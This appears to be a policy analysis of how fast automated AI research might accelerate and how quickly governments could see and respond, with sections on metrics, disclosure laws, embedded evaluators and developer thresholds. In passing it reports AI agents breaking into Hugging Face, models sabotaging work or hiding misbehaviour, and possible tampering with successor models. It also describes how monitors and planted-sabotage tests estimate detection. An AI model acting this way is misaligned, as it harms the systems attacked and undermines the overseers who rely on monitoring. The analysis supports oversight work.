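Specialists disagree most about computing power. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024 to estimate whether more research labour can make up for a lack of computing power. In one version of their model, it can. The other version assumes that useful experiments must grow along with the largest training runs, so extra labour is not enough and a software-driven explosion is impossible. Nobody has yet shown which version is right.

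Even a real bottleneck could allow a large speed-up. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* uses a formula in which computing power limits progress, and finds that an unlimited supply of superhuman AI researchers would still make software progress about 30 times faster. A government that needs months to respond might therefore still have too little time.

Data may run short too. Chan and colleagues cite a forecast that after 2028 the supply of internet data will grow too slowly to support even today's pace. In mathematics and coding, developers work around the shortage with reinforcement learning, because a program can check the answers. Much of AI research also suits this method, but checking an answer in biology often requires slow experiments.

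Extra researchers also cannot easily shorten long training runs. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses "generation time" to mean the time one cycle of the feedback loop takes. An agent can improve its own tools in seconds, but better pretraining takes months and a new kind of chip-making machine takes decades. If generation time cannot shrink towards zero, progress cannot grow without limit in a finite time. The standard model predicts such growth when *r* stays above 1. Ord thinks progress could plausibly speed up as machines replace people, settle at a much faster steady rate, and finally level off.

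Still, Ord points out that even if AI only made everything ten times faster, a decade's progress would happen every year. Generation time also matters for planning a response. If developers need three months for each new generation and a government takes six months to deal with a flaw in one model, developers will be two generations further on by the time the government acts.

The remaining friction is work that AI systems cannot do. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the research questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. They gave each question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model use and extra computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded what the agents wrote.

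The agents did almost all the engineering themselves, including repairing crashed machines and running hundreds of experiments. But the authors scored their papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. Both agents dropped their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after small and weak experiments. They spent less than half of their model budget, and when AI reviewers criticised the work, they added caveats instead of trying a new approach. Another run on one of the questions, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in much the same way.

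This is good evidence that agents in mid-2026 lacked research judgement, and it favours the view that people will remain a bottleneck. But it covers only two papers, the graders knew they were reading an AI's work, and developers have since released stronger models. Outsiders also do not know how much of the progress at the frontier requires open-ended research. If most progress comes from improving results that a program can score, agents may not need much of the judgement they lacked.

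### Why new data may not settle the dispute

The workshop that CSET held in July 2025 brought together people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. Those with strong views fell into two camps, one expecting rapid progress to systems far more capable than people, the other expecting slower progress and an early plateau. CSET describes four ways in which automation might unfold:

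- **Explosion:** AI systems do more and more of the research, and each improvement speeds up the next.
- **Fizzle:** automation keeps spreading, but it yields too little new progress to sustain the acceleration.
- **Amdahl's law,** named after a rule in computing: AI speeds up some tasks, and the tasks it cannot do hold back the rest.
- **Expanding pie:** progress may be very fast, but it keeps creating new kinds of work that only people can do.

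The participants reached no consensus on whether progress would accelerate or level off. CSET warned that new data might not settle the question, because each side can explain away evidence against its view. When models struggled to use a mouse and keyboard, for example, those who expected progress to level off could see a sign of limited intelligence, while those who expected acceleration could see a problem with the software tools that developers would soon fix. When agents take over more tasks, those who expect acceleration think the gains will speed up the rest, while the other side suspects that developers have automated the easy tasks first. The results from Kirgis and colleagues can be interpreted in the same two ways.

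Ord reaches a similar conclusion from the mathematics. Whether growth runs away depends on how progress responds to capability at every future level, but researchers can measure this only at levels already reached. Strong returns today are therefore evidence, but not proof, of a coming explosion. Near the threshold for runaway growth, small measurement errors could reverse the forecast.

The two camps did agree that an explosion is possible and that preparation should start now. In a survey the following month, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, the median expert gave a 20% chance that the combined growth rate of computing power and software efficiency would triple by 2029. The median superforecaster, someone with a strong record of predicting events, gave 8%. Those forecasts predate most of the automation that developers have since reported, but even an 8% chance would be high enough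 that a government should plan for more than one pace.

### A six-month response at ten times today's pace

Chan and colleagues used the estimates of *r* to calculate that the pace could rise tenfold after full automation if nothing else slowed it. Averaged across the three fields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so λ − β is 0.39. Each doubling of software quality then takes 76% as long as the one before. The first takes 4.5 months, and after about 8.5 doublings, or 17 months, the pace is ten times today's.

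At that point, what is now a year's worth of progress takes 5.2 weeks (52 ÷ 10). A government that needed six months to respond would act after five years' worth. Its response would have to work on systems that had advanced at least as much since it first became worried as AI has advanced since late 2021, a year before ChatGPT.

Such an acceleration could seem mild at first. In the first six months after full automation, software quality would double about 1.4 times, compared with 1.3 times at today's pace. In the six months before progress became ten times as fast as today, it would double about five times, which would take nearly two years at today's pace. Officials who had coped well with the first period might wrongly conclude that they could cope with the second.

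The 17-month figure is less certain than it looks. It depends on a λ of 1.40, which means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress, although in practice they would duplicate some of one another's work. Ho and Whitfill call such values unrealistic, but hope that the ratio of λ to β is sound. With the same ratio and a λ of 1, the pace would take about 23 months to rise tenfold. If *r* were below 1, the pace would never rise tenfold through software alone. But the five-week figure depends only on the tenfold pace, not on what caused it or how long it took to reach.

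### How quickly health officials respond to outbreaks

Public health officials already time their responses to outbreaks. The 7-1-7 target allows seven days to detect a suspected outbreak after it emerges, one day to notify the responsible health authority, and seven more days to complete the first seven steps of an effective response. These steps include starting an investigation, confirming the cause in a laboratory and setting up a body to coordinate the work.

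*Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response* (Bochner, Makumbi and colleagues, 2023) reconstructed the dates for 41 events in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda between 2018 and 2022. Unlike the pandemic preparedness scores, these dates show how officials performed in real events. Only 11 of the 41 events met all three parts of the target.

Two later studies found better results, *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response* in Thailand and *Adoption and use of the 7-1-7 metrics for effective detection* in Cambodia:

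| | Events | Detected in time | Notified in time | Responded in time | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five countries, 2018–22 | 41 | 54% | 71% | 49% | 27% |
| Thailand, 2024–25 | 1,435 | 85% | 73% | 83% | 50% |
| Cambodia, 2023–25 | 58 | 62% | 88% | 86% | 48% |

The rows can't be ranked fairly against each other. Officials in the five countries chose which events to study, and Thailand's percentages leave out events with missing dates, so its 50% is based on only 827 of the 1,435 events. But in all three rows, at least half of the events missed some part of the target.

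Median times hide the longest delays. In the five-country study, the median time to detection was six days, which met the target, but nearly half of the events missed the target and one took 157 days to detect. Officials took a first step within a day of notification in 80% of events, but the median time to complete all the steps that applied was eight days, and the longest was 72. A government that measured only the time to its first step would therefore greatly underestimate how long its response took.

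Most obstacles to detection were in clinics and communities, where health workers often did not suspect the disease. Notification and response more often stalled at the district or state level. In Liberia, according to *Adoption and use of the 7-1-7 timeliness metrics for detection*, officials reported at least one obstacle to early response in 82% of 134 events, compared with 57% for detection and 15% for notification.

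Speed also varied with the disease. In the five countries, officials completed the early response on time in 9 of 11 outbreaks of viral haemorrhagic fevers, such as Lassa fever, but in only 1 of 10 outbreaks of vaccine-preventable diseases, such as measles. A government that responds quickly to one kind of AI incident may likewise be slow to respond to another. The study shows that response times can be measured and reveal bottlenecks. It does not show that 7-1-7 is the right standard, because Bochner and colleagues did not test whether meeting the target reduced deaths.

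### What an AI clock would time

The most important choice is when to start the clock. Bochner and colleagues use three rules, depending on the event, and each has a possible counterpart in AI:

| Kind of event | When the outbreak clock starts | When an AI clock could start |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual rise | Cases of a familiar disease pass a set level | The share of research that agents complete on their own passes a set level |
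| New threat | The first patient has symptoms | An agent takes its first unauthorised action |
| Other | The event first meets the country's criteria for reporting | A test result first meets agreed criteria for danger |

All three AI clocks start with an event inside a company, often before anyone has noticed it. Investigators would have to work out the starting date afterwards from the developer's records, much as health officials trace an outbreak back to the first patient. Starting the clock when ministers hear the news would be easier, but it would not penalize a government for finding out late. A government that learned of an escaped agent after three months and acted within two days would get a score of two days.

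Besides the start date, investigators would need to record when the developer noticed the event, when the responsible authority learned of it, when experts confirmed it, when somebody ordered an action, and when outsiders confirmed that the action had worked. The 7-1-7 target has no separate time limit for deciding whether to act. That may be reasonable for outbreaks, where few people dispute that officials should investigate. But halting a company's research is costly and contentious, so the decision could take longer than everything else.

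The numbers in the 7-1-7 target should not carry over to AI. They add up to 15 days, and at ten times today's pace, AI would progress as much in 15 days as it now does in about five months. Each time limit should come from the response window for a particular action, so it must change with the pace of progress.

### Preparedness at several paces

Since experts cannot agree how fast AI progress will become, a single statement that a government is prepared depends on an unstated forecast. An evaluator can avoid this by stating the result separately for each pace:

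preparedness at a given pace = P(response time < response window | the event occurs and progress has that pace)

Suppose again that the government needs six weeks to respond, and that the first sign comes when AI systems are a year of progress at today's pace away from the point of no return.

| Pace of progress | Response window | Result of a six-week response |
|---|---|---|
| Today's | 52 weeks | 46 weeks to spare |
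| Twice today's | 26 weeks | 20 weeks to spare |
| Ten times today's | 5.2 weeks | About 6 days late |
| Thirty times today's | 12 days | About 30 days late |

A real evaluation would give a probability in each row, because governments' response times vary as widely as those of health officials. It should also include at least one pace that the evaluators think unlikely. Twice today's pace is not extreme, since it would only repeat the speed-up METR estimated at Anthropic over the past year.

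The table also shows that if this government cut its decision time from two weeks to one, it would respond just in time at ten times today's pace. At thirty times, it would still be more than two weeks late even if it decided instantly, because seeing, verifying and acting would take four weeks.

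## Seeing what happens inside AI companies

Responding to a warning sign starts with seeing it, which depends on the AI companies because they own nearly all the records of automated research. A developer's staff may already be using a new model to build its successor while the public still thinks the previous model is the latest.

Until recently, outside testers often examined only the final version of a model, shortly before release, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Apollo, which studies whether AI systems deceive or undermine their developers, thinks this is too late. A model used only by staff could already tamper with its successor, and the danger depends partly on how well the company monitors its systems, which a test of the model cannot reveal. Apollo adds that such tests could not have caught OpenAI's agents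 before they broke into Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo was seeking inside access to AI companies for itself, but its point about timing holds whoever does the testing.

METR designed the exercise behind its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* to be repeated at intervals, whether or not a company was about to release anything. Several companies let evaluators use their most capable internal models and read the models' chains of thought. The companies also shared private information about how they monitored AI and how fast they were progressing, and they decided which of it could appear in the public report.

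### What to measure

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, a paper from March, propose 14 metrics. Some track how much of the research AI systems do and how fast AI is improving. Others concern oversight, which means that people understand the research and exercise informed control over it:

oversight gap = oversight needed − oversight achieved

Automation can widen this gap, because agents produce more work to check while fewer people keep the hands-on knowledge needed to check it. It can also narrow the gap, because agents leave detailed logs and free up people's time. The share of work that agents do therefore can't show whether people are keeping up.

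The table covers ten of the metrics. The other four are gains in computing efficiency, tests for misaligned behaviour, tests of whether monitoring catches planted sabotage, and experiments comparing people, AI systems and mixed teams.

| Metric | What it would reveal | Who holds the data | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests of research skills | Which research tasks AI systems could do | Companies; outsiders too, once a model is released | Test tasks are tidier than real research, and answers leak into training data |
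| Staff surveys | Where staff think AI saves time | Companies | People misjudge their own productivity |
| AI's part in major decisions | Whether people still choose the direction | Companies | Staff may play down AI's role |
| Researchers' use of time | A shift from doing research to directing and checking agents | Companies, if they install tracking software | Software can't see how hard someone is thinking |
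| Defects in AI-produced work | Whether review catches errors | Companies | Companies define "defect" and "review" differently |
| AI subversion incidents | How often AI systems sabotage work or hide misbehaviour | Companies | Nobody counts the attempts that nobody detects |
| Number of researchers | Whether a company needs fewer people | Companies; partly visible on LinkedIn | Numbers may stay high until automation is almost complete |
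| Use of computing power | Whether more of it goes to running agents internally | Companies; outsiders can estimate | Companies decide how to classify each job |
| Capital share of research spending | Whether money is moving from people to computers | Companies' finance departments | Prices and pay change for other reasons |
| AI permission lists | What AI systems may do without human approval | Companies | A list records the rules, which staff may not follow |

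The capital share is spending on computing power divided by all spending on AI research and development. Suppose a developer spends £8 billion on computing and £2 billion on researchers, for a capital share of 80%. If the price of computing rises by half, the share goes up to 86%, although agents are doing no more of the work. The measure is useful because accountants can audit it, but a company could still influence it by moving shared chips between its research budget and its budget for serving customers.

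How researchers spend their time is a more direct measure of the work. If they stop writing code and spend their days directing agents and reading what the agents produce, Chan and colleagues would count that as strong evidence of automation. But a fall in review hours could mean either that the agents have become more reliable or that reviewers have stopped reading carefully. The defect rate would help to tell these apart, which is one reason Chan and colleagues recommend using the metrics together.

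Counts of AI subversion incidents have the same weakness as COVID-19 death counts. Suppose that agents make 100 attempts to sabotage or conceal something in one year and that the company detects 20% of them. The next year they make 50 attempts and better monitoring detects 80%. The count rises from 20 to 40 while the true number halves. Planted sabotage offers a correction, because it provides an estimate of the detection rate:

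estimated attempts = incidents detected ÷ share of planted attempts detected

This recovers 100 for the first year and 50 for the second. It assumes that real attempts are as easy to detect as planted ones. If real attempts are harder to detect, the true number is higher than the estimate.

Surveys are the easiest metric to collect, and companies have relied on them too much. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about risk because of its small sample, framing and coarse questions. The amount of code written is no better a metric by itself. Anthropic found that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and called this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true gain. Even code that passes its tests may not be good enough to use. METR's *Notes*,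 a running list of its informal research, reports that software maintainers would have rejected about half of the test-passing changes that recent agents wrote for a well-known benchmark.

The figures that Anthropic and OpenAI published in September 2026 provide some of this information. Anthropic published its figure of 26% for automated work with measures of oversight and of how the company uses its computing power. OpenAI's main figures, its "research intern" and the three days of agent work for each day of human work, concern only automation. The two companies' numbers also can't be compared, because OpenAI's figure can include closely supervised work. Three days of agent work for each human day would put the agents' share at 75%, but that doesn't mean OpenAI had automated three times as much as Anthropic. Each company chose its own definitions and could change them.

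For the most sensitive metrics, such as AI's part in major decisions, Chan and colleagues suggest confidential reports to governments, perhaps as industry-wide averages. Averages would protect trade secrets, but they could hide an intelligence explosion, which would probably begin in one company. If four developers had automated 20% of their research and a fifth had automated 80%, the average would be only 32%.

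### A change that outsiders missed for nine months

Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model the first three words, looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate", and repeats this for every token in the sample:

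loss = average of −ln(probability the model gave to the token that came next)

A probability of 50% contributes 0.69 to the average, and 60% contributes 0.51, so lower is better.

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of pretraining loss, going back to GPT-3.5, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pachocki writes that the decision to publish took some thought, since competitors can see from the numbers where OpenAI stands. Two days later METR published *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), which fitted two straight lines to the data, all measured on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year since then, 7.1 times as fast. The probability that a model typically gives to the right token would rise by about 2% in a year at the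 old rate and by 17% at the new one.

How long this went unseen depends on the date you count from. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) points out that the improvement began with GPT-5.3, and Epoch AI dates the release of GPT-5.3 Codex to 5 February.

| When the clock starts | Delay until 22 November |
|---|---|
| Early December 2025, if OpenAI had finished pretraining the model two months before release | About 350 days |
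| 5 February 2026, when it released the model | 290 days |
| 1 July 2026, if it needed several more models to be sure of the trend | 144 days |

The middle row, nine and a half months, is the best estimate because it needs no guess about what OpenAI knew privately. The first row is closer to the rule that the clock starts at the first detectable sign, but only OpenAI knows the true date. Even with a generous allowance for the company's own uncertainty, the last row gives a delay of almost five months. If progress were ten times faster than it is today, a 290-day delay would cover about eight years of progress at today's pace.

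During those months outsiders could test each model that OpenAI released, but the public scores didn't show the break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how well they use the chance to write longer answers, so a better pretrained model may not immediately score higher. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) had warned in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the capabilities most relevant to research were becoming harder to measure.

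Public data is sometimes enough, though. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a pseudonymous writer's running notes, points out that Anthropic's models began improving about twice as fast in late 2025, as shown by the public Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's rate of improvement had risen by a similar amount about a year earlier, when it introduced models trained to reason at length. The writer suspects that Anthropic was catching up on the same technique, and doubts that AI help with research caused the speedup.

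OpenAI's loss record could also be explained without AI contributing to the research. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated human research at once. The curve would then drop steeply whether or not AI systems had contributed. This is a serious alternative because OpenAI's public statements support parts of it and the new trend is less than a year old. The measurement is also in doubt. OpenAI's test sample was small, the company changed how it divides text into tokens between models, and Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact. It took nine months for the world to see this sign, and specialists are still verifying what it means.

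A government that watched only pretraining loss would also have missed the previous big change. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (Ivanov) estimates that, when their loss stays the same, openly available reasoning models improve at 52% of the speed of the best open models overall (interval 35% to 75%). Loss is worth reporting to governments, but alongside other measures.

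Pachocki's disclosure of OpenAI's loss curve prompted Kaplan to publish Anthropic's twelve days later, on 4 December. Each company can choose its own test text and how to split it into tokens, so the curves are more useful for showing when each company sped up than for showing which is ahead.

### What the law requires developers to report

OpenAI chose to publish its loss record. Four sets of rules require frontier developers to report some information. METR's *Notes* lists a guide to all four, which Kodama, Chen and Xu wrote for staff at these companies.

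| Rules | In force | What developers must report or publish |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Since January 2026 | A safety framework; critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger; summaries of their own assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months |
| New York's RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | A safety framework; critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
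| Illinois's SB 315 | From the start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus an independent audit every year from 2028 |
| EU code of practice | For companies that sign it | A safety report on each of the most capable models around the time it goes on the market; serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

New York's duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and the fine for a first violation can reach $1 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). That fine is trivial for a company of that size, so the law's effect will depend more on embarrassment and on how regulators treat repeat offenders. Illinois is the first American state to require audits of frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

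These duties would probably not have revealed the change in OpenAI's loss, because incident reports cover harm and dangerous behaviour, not faster progress. A developer could double the share of research that its agents do without having to report it, as long as no incident occurred. The deadlines are also less strict than they look. California's 15 days begin when the developer discovers the incident, so a company that takes three months to notice one can still report it on time.

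Joe Kwon, who also worked on the metrics paper, and Stephen Casper examined the American and European rules of 2025 in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026). They found three gaps:

- The rules often depend on whether a developer has deployed a model or put it on the market, so lawyers can dispute whether a model that only staff use is covered at all.
- Assessments describe a system at one moment, while companies keep changing the systems they use internally.
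- Regulators know only what companies tell them, and may not know enough to ask for more.

California's summaries partly close the first gap, because the law explicitly covers internal use. They are probably the most useful of the existing duties for seeing automated AI research early. But developers write the summaries themselves and send them to the state's emergency services office, and the summaries cover catastrophic risk rather than how much research AI systems do. Quarterly summaries would also be too infrequent if the response window shrank to five weeks. None of the four regimes requires developers to tell the British government anything.

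### Assessors inside the companies

Since laws cover so little of this activity, the main advance of late 2026 was voluntary. Both companies had promised outside assessment in September, and both signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, under which developers pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

METR had already spent August to October studying how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR interviewed researchers and saw internal measurements of training and test scores for unreleased models, but it neither requested nor received access to the models themselves. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and it later redacted most of the key evidence. METR had the right to disclose the redactions and to say whether its findings depended on the missing material.

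The study still showed that Anthropic's estimate of how much AI was speeding up its research was higher than the public could have known. In August the company had said publicly that the speedup was significant, though less than twofold. In the report's confidential version, its central estimate was only just below two, and it called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. The public statement was accurate, but a reader would have taken it to mean well short of two, and an outside assessor's job is to find that kind of difference.

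In October Anthropic went further. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), it announced employee-like access for a METR team and said that evaluators should hold no equity in the companies they assess. The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment and can use its internal tools, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026). *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto the conclusions they publish, though it can require redactions of certain sensitive findings. If Anthropic redacted as heavily as it did in the earlier study, the public would again get a verdict without most of the evidence.

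OpenAI's arrangement, announced in November, is narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. The protocols also cover disputes and conflicts of interest.

Apollo's part is the most relevant to automated research. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a plan for six people to spend four months finding out whether OpenAI's models try to subvert human control, including when staff use them internally, and whether anyone reading the models' reasoning would notice. Transluce has six weeks on site to judge how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. That may be enough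 time to review a set of tests, but it is too short to watch a developer build a new generation of models.

By 4 December, Apollo said that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, possibly so much that Apollo would be unable to determine whether the models can act against their users or whether safeguards would detect it (EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026)). The public learned of this because Apollo had negotiated the right to explain the conditions of its work. That right may matter more than any single finding, since readers can learn little from a report of "no evidence of subversion" if they don't know what the assessors were allowed to examine.

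Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but argues that the pilot falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged on 12 September. He also notes that nobody was forcing OpenAI to do any of this. The main weakness of embedded assessment as a source of warning is that it is voluntary, so a company can narrow it when outsiders most need it. The assessors' published reports may also reach a government no sooner than they reach everyone else.

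### Testing whether outsiders can see

An evaluator could score a government's visibility by counting the arrangements above, but that would repeat the mistake of the pandemic indices. The direct test is to measure the delay:

detection delay = date the government knew − date of the internal event

The government and the company would first agree on which kinds of event matter. Good candidates are a new model becoming available to most staff, the share of research completed without close supervision passing a set level, and any change that lets agents act without human approval. After six months, an auditor would draw a sample of these events from the company's logs and check when the responsible officials learned of each. The auditor should choose the sample because the company would tend to remember the events it had reported.

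Suppose that officials learned of five events after 4 days, 9 days, 30 days, 290 days and never. The median delay is 30 days, and they met a two-week standard in two of the five cases. Leaving out the event they never discovered would lower the median to 19.5 days, making the government's performance look better because it missed an event. The auditor should also record when the company itself noticed each event, since a company that is slow to notice events needs a different remedy from one that conceals them.

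A second test would check whether auditors catch false information. With the company's consent, a few of its staff would alter some of the records that an auditor receives, for instance by listing agents' computing jobs as customer use or by understating the share of unsupervised work. They would give a third party a sealed record of the changes. The auditor would know that such tests happen but not when. Some rounds would contain no alterations, so an auditor could not pass by reporting a problem every time. Afterwards, the third party would make sure that nobody published the false figures.

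A few successes would prove less than they seem to. If an auditor finds all *n* planted discrepancies, the lowest detection rate consistent with that result, at the usual 95% confidence, is:

lowest plausible detection rate = 0.05^(1/*n*)

That is 55% for five discrepancies and 86% for twenty. An auditor who has found all five might therefore still miss almost half of such discrepancies in future. The discrepancies should also vary in how hard they are to find, and some should be as subtle as the difference between Anthropic's public and private estimates, which no arithmetic check would reveal.

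Auditors can also check one another's work. Irene Solaiman, the head of policy at Hugging Face, argued when METR moved into Anthropic that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Two teams could use the same records to estimate separately how much AI had sped up a company's research. They might well disagree, because METR found that much of what it saw at Anthropic could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. Ministers could use the size of the disagreement to judge how much weight to put on either estimate.

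The company's staff would test separately whether an auditor notices missing records, since altered records cannot show this. They would remove a whole class of computing jobs from the files they hand over. A good auditor would add up the remaining jobs, compare the total with what the chips could have done or with the electricity bill, and ask what the rest of the computing was used for.

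## Deciding when to act and who may decide

An auditor who finds that a developer has hidden some of its computing jobs needs someone to tell, and that person needs to know what to do. A trigger settles both in advance. It consists of an observable condition, a named decision-maker, a stated action and a deadline.

For example, Britain might adopt a rule that applies when an auditor confirms that agents did more than half of a developer's research and development in one month with only high-level supervision. Within five days, the technology secretary would have to either forbid the developer to start new training runs or publish her reasons for not doing so. This rule is invented, but Anthropic reported 26% on the same measure in August.

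When a trigger isn't tied to an observable condition, people argue about whether it has been met. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network argued in Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) that if the break-in did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" level for cyber capabilities, the company needed to explain how the level worked. Fortune also reported the view that the level might require a more severe flaw, such as one that gives an attacker deep control of a computer's operating system. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines the level partly by attacks on "many hardened real-world critical systems" but doesn't say how many, so either view could be right.

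If no decision-maker is named, everyone can agree that the condition has occurred and still wait for somebody else to act. Burnham wants countries to agree that "we can tell when it is going wrong and step in", according to the Prime Minister's Office, which does not specify who would step in. Officials also need a stated action, or they will have to negotiate what to do when they should already be doing it. For example, President Biden's 2023 order required agencies to test models but did not specify what to do about bad results.

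Without a deadline, the decision-maker can keep asking for more evidence. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group can respond to worrying test results by asking for a "deep dive", and OpenAI's framework sets no limit on how long that can take. A deadline also needs a default outcome, or the decision-maker can avoid choosing by letting it pass. In the invented British rule, the ban on new training runs could take effect automatically if the technology secretary had done nothing by the fifth day.

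### What the developers have committed themselves to

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each have thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that it still bases its approach to the most serious risks on the *Preparedness Framework*. The table gives Anthropic's thresholds from the 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's from the 2025 versions of its Frontier Safety Framework. Anthropic has since retreated from its commitment to pause development.

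| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower threshold | "High": the model helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | The model can do all the work of an entry-level researcher who works remotely | AI has substantially accelerated AI progress compared with past rates |
| What it requires | Stronger security | Stronger security, and a written case that the model's own misbehaviour poses little risk | Stronger security and a response plan |
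| Higher threshold | "Critical": a superhuman research agent, or progress at five times the 2024 pace for several months | Two years of progress, at the average pace of 2018–24, in one year | The model can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost |
| What it requires | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | Still stronger security | Still stronger security; the response plan may put development on hold |
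| Who decides | OpenAI's leadership, on the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation and with oversight by a board committee | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Google's own governance bodies |

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, rates GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for self-improvement and places the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol below that level. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports the same ratings. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) quotes a passage from the card saying that Astra is the first model rated "High" for self-improvement that OpenAI has deployed *externally*. This leaves open whether a model used only by OpenAI's staff had reached that level earlier.

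According to the forecasting company FutureSearch, Google DeepMind's model card for Gemini 4 Argon lists both of its thresholds as not reached. FutureSearch estimated a roughly 31% chance that Google will report crossing either one before the end of 2027. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 was still below its lower threshold, relying partly on the kind of staff survey that METR found to be weak evidence.

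The "High" rating for self-improvement appears to have required nothing new from OpenAI. Under the framework, the rating requires only security controls of a certain standard, which Astra already needed because of its biological and cyber risk ratings. OpenAI did increase its monitoring and its checks on the model's behaviour. Mowshowitz credits the company for admitting that Astra had reached the High level, but doubts that the new measures would be enough when most needed.

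Anthropic's higher threshold is a doubling of the pace of progress, and the company's confidential estimate of its speed-up was only just below that. Whether it has crossed the threshold therefore depends on which years count as normal, which measure of progress it uses and how it rounds. In 2025, Anthropic's policy gave that judgement to two of its own executives.

The law gives these promises some force. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for failing to follow its own published safety framework, although the developer may change the framework if it publishes its reasons. In the document it wrote for legal purposes, OpenAI applies only the relevant parts of its *Preparedness Framework* and says some of its internal practices go beyond what the law requires. So a court might not treat the promise to halt at "Critical" as binding.

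### Does OpenAI's "Critical" level respond too late?

*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a LessWrong post of 2 May 2026, argues that most of the acceleration the "Critical" level should guard against would happen before the level applied. OpenAI can reach the level in two ways. One is to build "a superhuman research-scientist agent", which the post dismisses because a model that good is already too dangerous to serve as a warning. The other is to produce each generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and to sustain that pace "for several months".

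Suppose that "several" means six. Six months at five times the old pace yields two and a half years' worth of progress. If the pace took two months to climb steadily from one to five, it would average three over the climb and add another half a year:

(6 months × 5) + (2 months × 3) = 36 months

This matches the post's estimate of about three years, which assumes that the pace stops rising at five. In OpenAI's own example, a new generation arrives every four weeks, so the company could produce six during the six months it spent confirming the trend.

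The delay is long compared with the time available to respond. Suppose AI systems were a year away from a point of no return at the 2024 pace of progress. At five times that pace, they would reach it in about ten weeks, so a rule that needs six months of evidence would act too late.

The post also objects that nobody can measure the condition, because OpenAI defines neither a generation of progress nor "several months". It cites an Epoch AI estimate of how quickly algorithms improve, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months, and suggests that this uncertainty might make even a fivefold acceleration undetectable. That overstates the problem if the acceleration lasts, because the top of the interval is only about three times the bottom. The objection is more plausible if the acceleration has lasted only a few months.

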